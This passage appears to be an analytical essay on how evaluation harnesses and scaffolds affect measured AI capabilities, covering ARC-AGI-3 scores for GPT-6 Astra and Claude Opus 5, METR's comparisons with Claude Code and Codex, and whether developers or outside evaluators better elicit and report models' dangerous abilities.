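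ARC Prize made its original choice because it wants to compare models under identical conditions and thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with a minimal interface. A standard score is useful for comparing models but a poor estimate of what a user can get from one.

When GPT-6 Astra came out, some people drew the opposite lesson from the two scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for basing claims about artificial general intelligence on the 99.9% figure. That criticism is fair, and ARC Prize itself says the score doesn't prove general intelligence. But the headline overstates the harness's role. The harness lets the model keep its earlier thoughts, as a person playing the game would, and doesn't solve any part of the game for it.

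When the software around a model does more, it is less clear how much of the result to credit to the model. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. The model built maze solvers and other tools for particular games, and ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. For judging risk, this distinction matters less than whether people who might misuse the model could get the same software.

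### METR's scaffolds and developers' products

METR found no significant difference on software tasks between its own scaffolds and the developers' agent software, Claude Code and Codex, although the ARC-AGI-3 results might suggest a large advantage for the developers' software. METR had also tried Claude Code with two earlier Claude models and seen no major improvement.

METR already chooses a scaffold to suit each model, which may explain part of this result. In preliminary tests, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. METR compared each developer's product with the scaffold that seemed to suit that developer's model, so its baseline was stronger than that of a tester who uses one scaffold for every model.

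METR had to fix its own test before it could fairly compare its scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. It looked for tasks on which either product did much worse than METR's scaffolds, and found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Finding the error required no special access, but if METR hadn't read the runs from those tasks, it would have underestimated the developers' products.

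Some of the remaining failures came from how the models behaved in these products. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In a task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them in a script that didn't print the results. Better instructions might prevent such mistakes.

The comparison is incomplete because METR tested Codex with the general GPT-5 model instead of GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had made for Codex. METR doubted that the specialised model would more than double the time horizon. A smaller improvement could still be important, though part of it would come from the different model rather than a better scaffold.

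The two cases suggest that testers underestimate a model most when their set-up removes something basic, such as the model's memory of its own reasoning. If the set-up has no such fault, the developer's more polished scaffold may add little. This conclusion is better supported for METR's software tasks than for other kinds of work, where scaffolds have sometimes made a large difference.

### Developers who miss abilities

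In 2025, critics argued that AI companies also fail to draw out the full extent of their own models' dangerous abilities in tests, for instance by not fine-tuning the models on the kind of task being tested. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, a model that anyone could retrain, is an exception.

For a closed model, a company can reply that customers, like outside evaluators, can't retrain it, so the test reflects what customers could do. This defence is reasonable if the company is worried only about customers, but it doesn't cover the company's own staff or a thief who has the weights. A company can also reply that further work would hardly change the result, as OpenAI did when it declined to use a stronger scaffold in all its tests of gpt-oss.

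Developers also have more reason to improve some scores than others, because a high programming score attracts customers but a high hacking score may lead to restrictions. CAISI found that Z.ai had published coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for hacking or safeguards. Outsiders' results were the only ones available for comparison in those areas, so Z.ai's greater knowledge of the model did not make the public estimate more accurate.

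Cases where outsiders clearly beat a developer at testing its own model are harder to find. Claude Opus 5 looks like one at first. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The chip company NVIDIA then announced that its AVO agent system had reached 100% with the same model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar result with openly published software.

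But the 30.2% came from ARC Prize's standard set-up, not from Anthropic's best effort. ARC Prize also tested only one level of reasoning effort on these games because it had little time with the model. On GPT-6 Astra, going from that level to the highest raised the standard score by about 8 points. The comparison therefore shows that better software can get much higher scores from Opus 5, but it doesn't show that NVIDIA or Strands Agents knew the model better than Anthropic did.

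Both companies were also promoting their own software. If they used the public games, the comparison with ARC Prize's figure may not be fair, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard with the official harness. A team can also study public games while it improves its software, which tends to inflate the final score. Still, two teams reported the same large improvement, and ARC Prize measured similar ones for other models. The standard set-up probably underestimated Opus 5 greatly, even if the exact scores are somewhat doubtful.

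There is stronger evidence that METR's software outperformed a developer's, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much better in METR's scaffold than in a preliminary test with OpenAI's Codex. Scaffolds built outside OpenAI also raised o1-preview's coding scores after its release. But OpenAI's testers may have had better methods that they didn't publish.

Outsiders have one advantage even over a skilled developer, which is that there are many of them. If 50 teams each have a 5% chance of finding a much better way to use a model, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

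1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Real teams share ideas and often try the same things, so the true figure would be lower. The example also assumes that the teams have access to the model for long enough to try. Only a few outside teams have access before release, when their findings would be most useful to the developer.

### Judging evidence from inside a company

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR used internal information to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration. This is a different kind of comparison, because both parties were judging evidence about the company.

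This is evidence against simply deferring to developers. Anthropic's staff knew their models and their daily work better than METR did, yet METR reached a less reassuring conclusion once it could see some of the same information. Differences in judgement, methods or incentives could explain this. METR was also writing roughly three months later, so it may have had data that Anthropic's staff lacked in August.

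The assessment doesn't show that METR is better at eliciting a model's capabilities. Estimating the speed of research means deciding how to interpret records of past work, and a team could be very good at that but only average at elicitation.

Outside readers can't fully judge the disagreement between METR and Anthropic because Anthropic redacted key evidence before METR published its assessment. Another evaluator would need access to the same internal records to check which of them read the evidence correctly.
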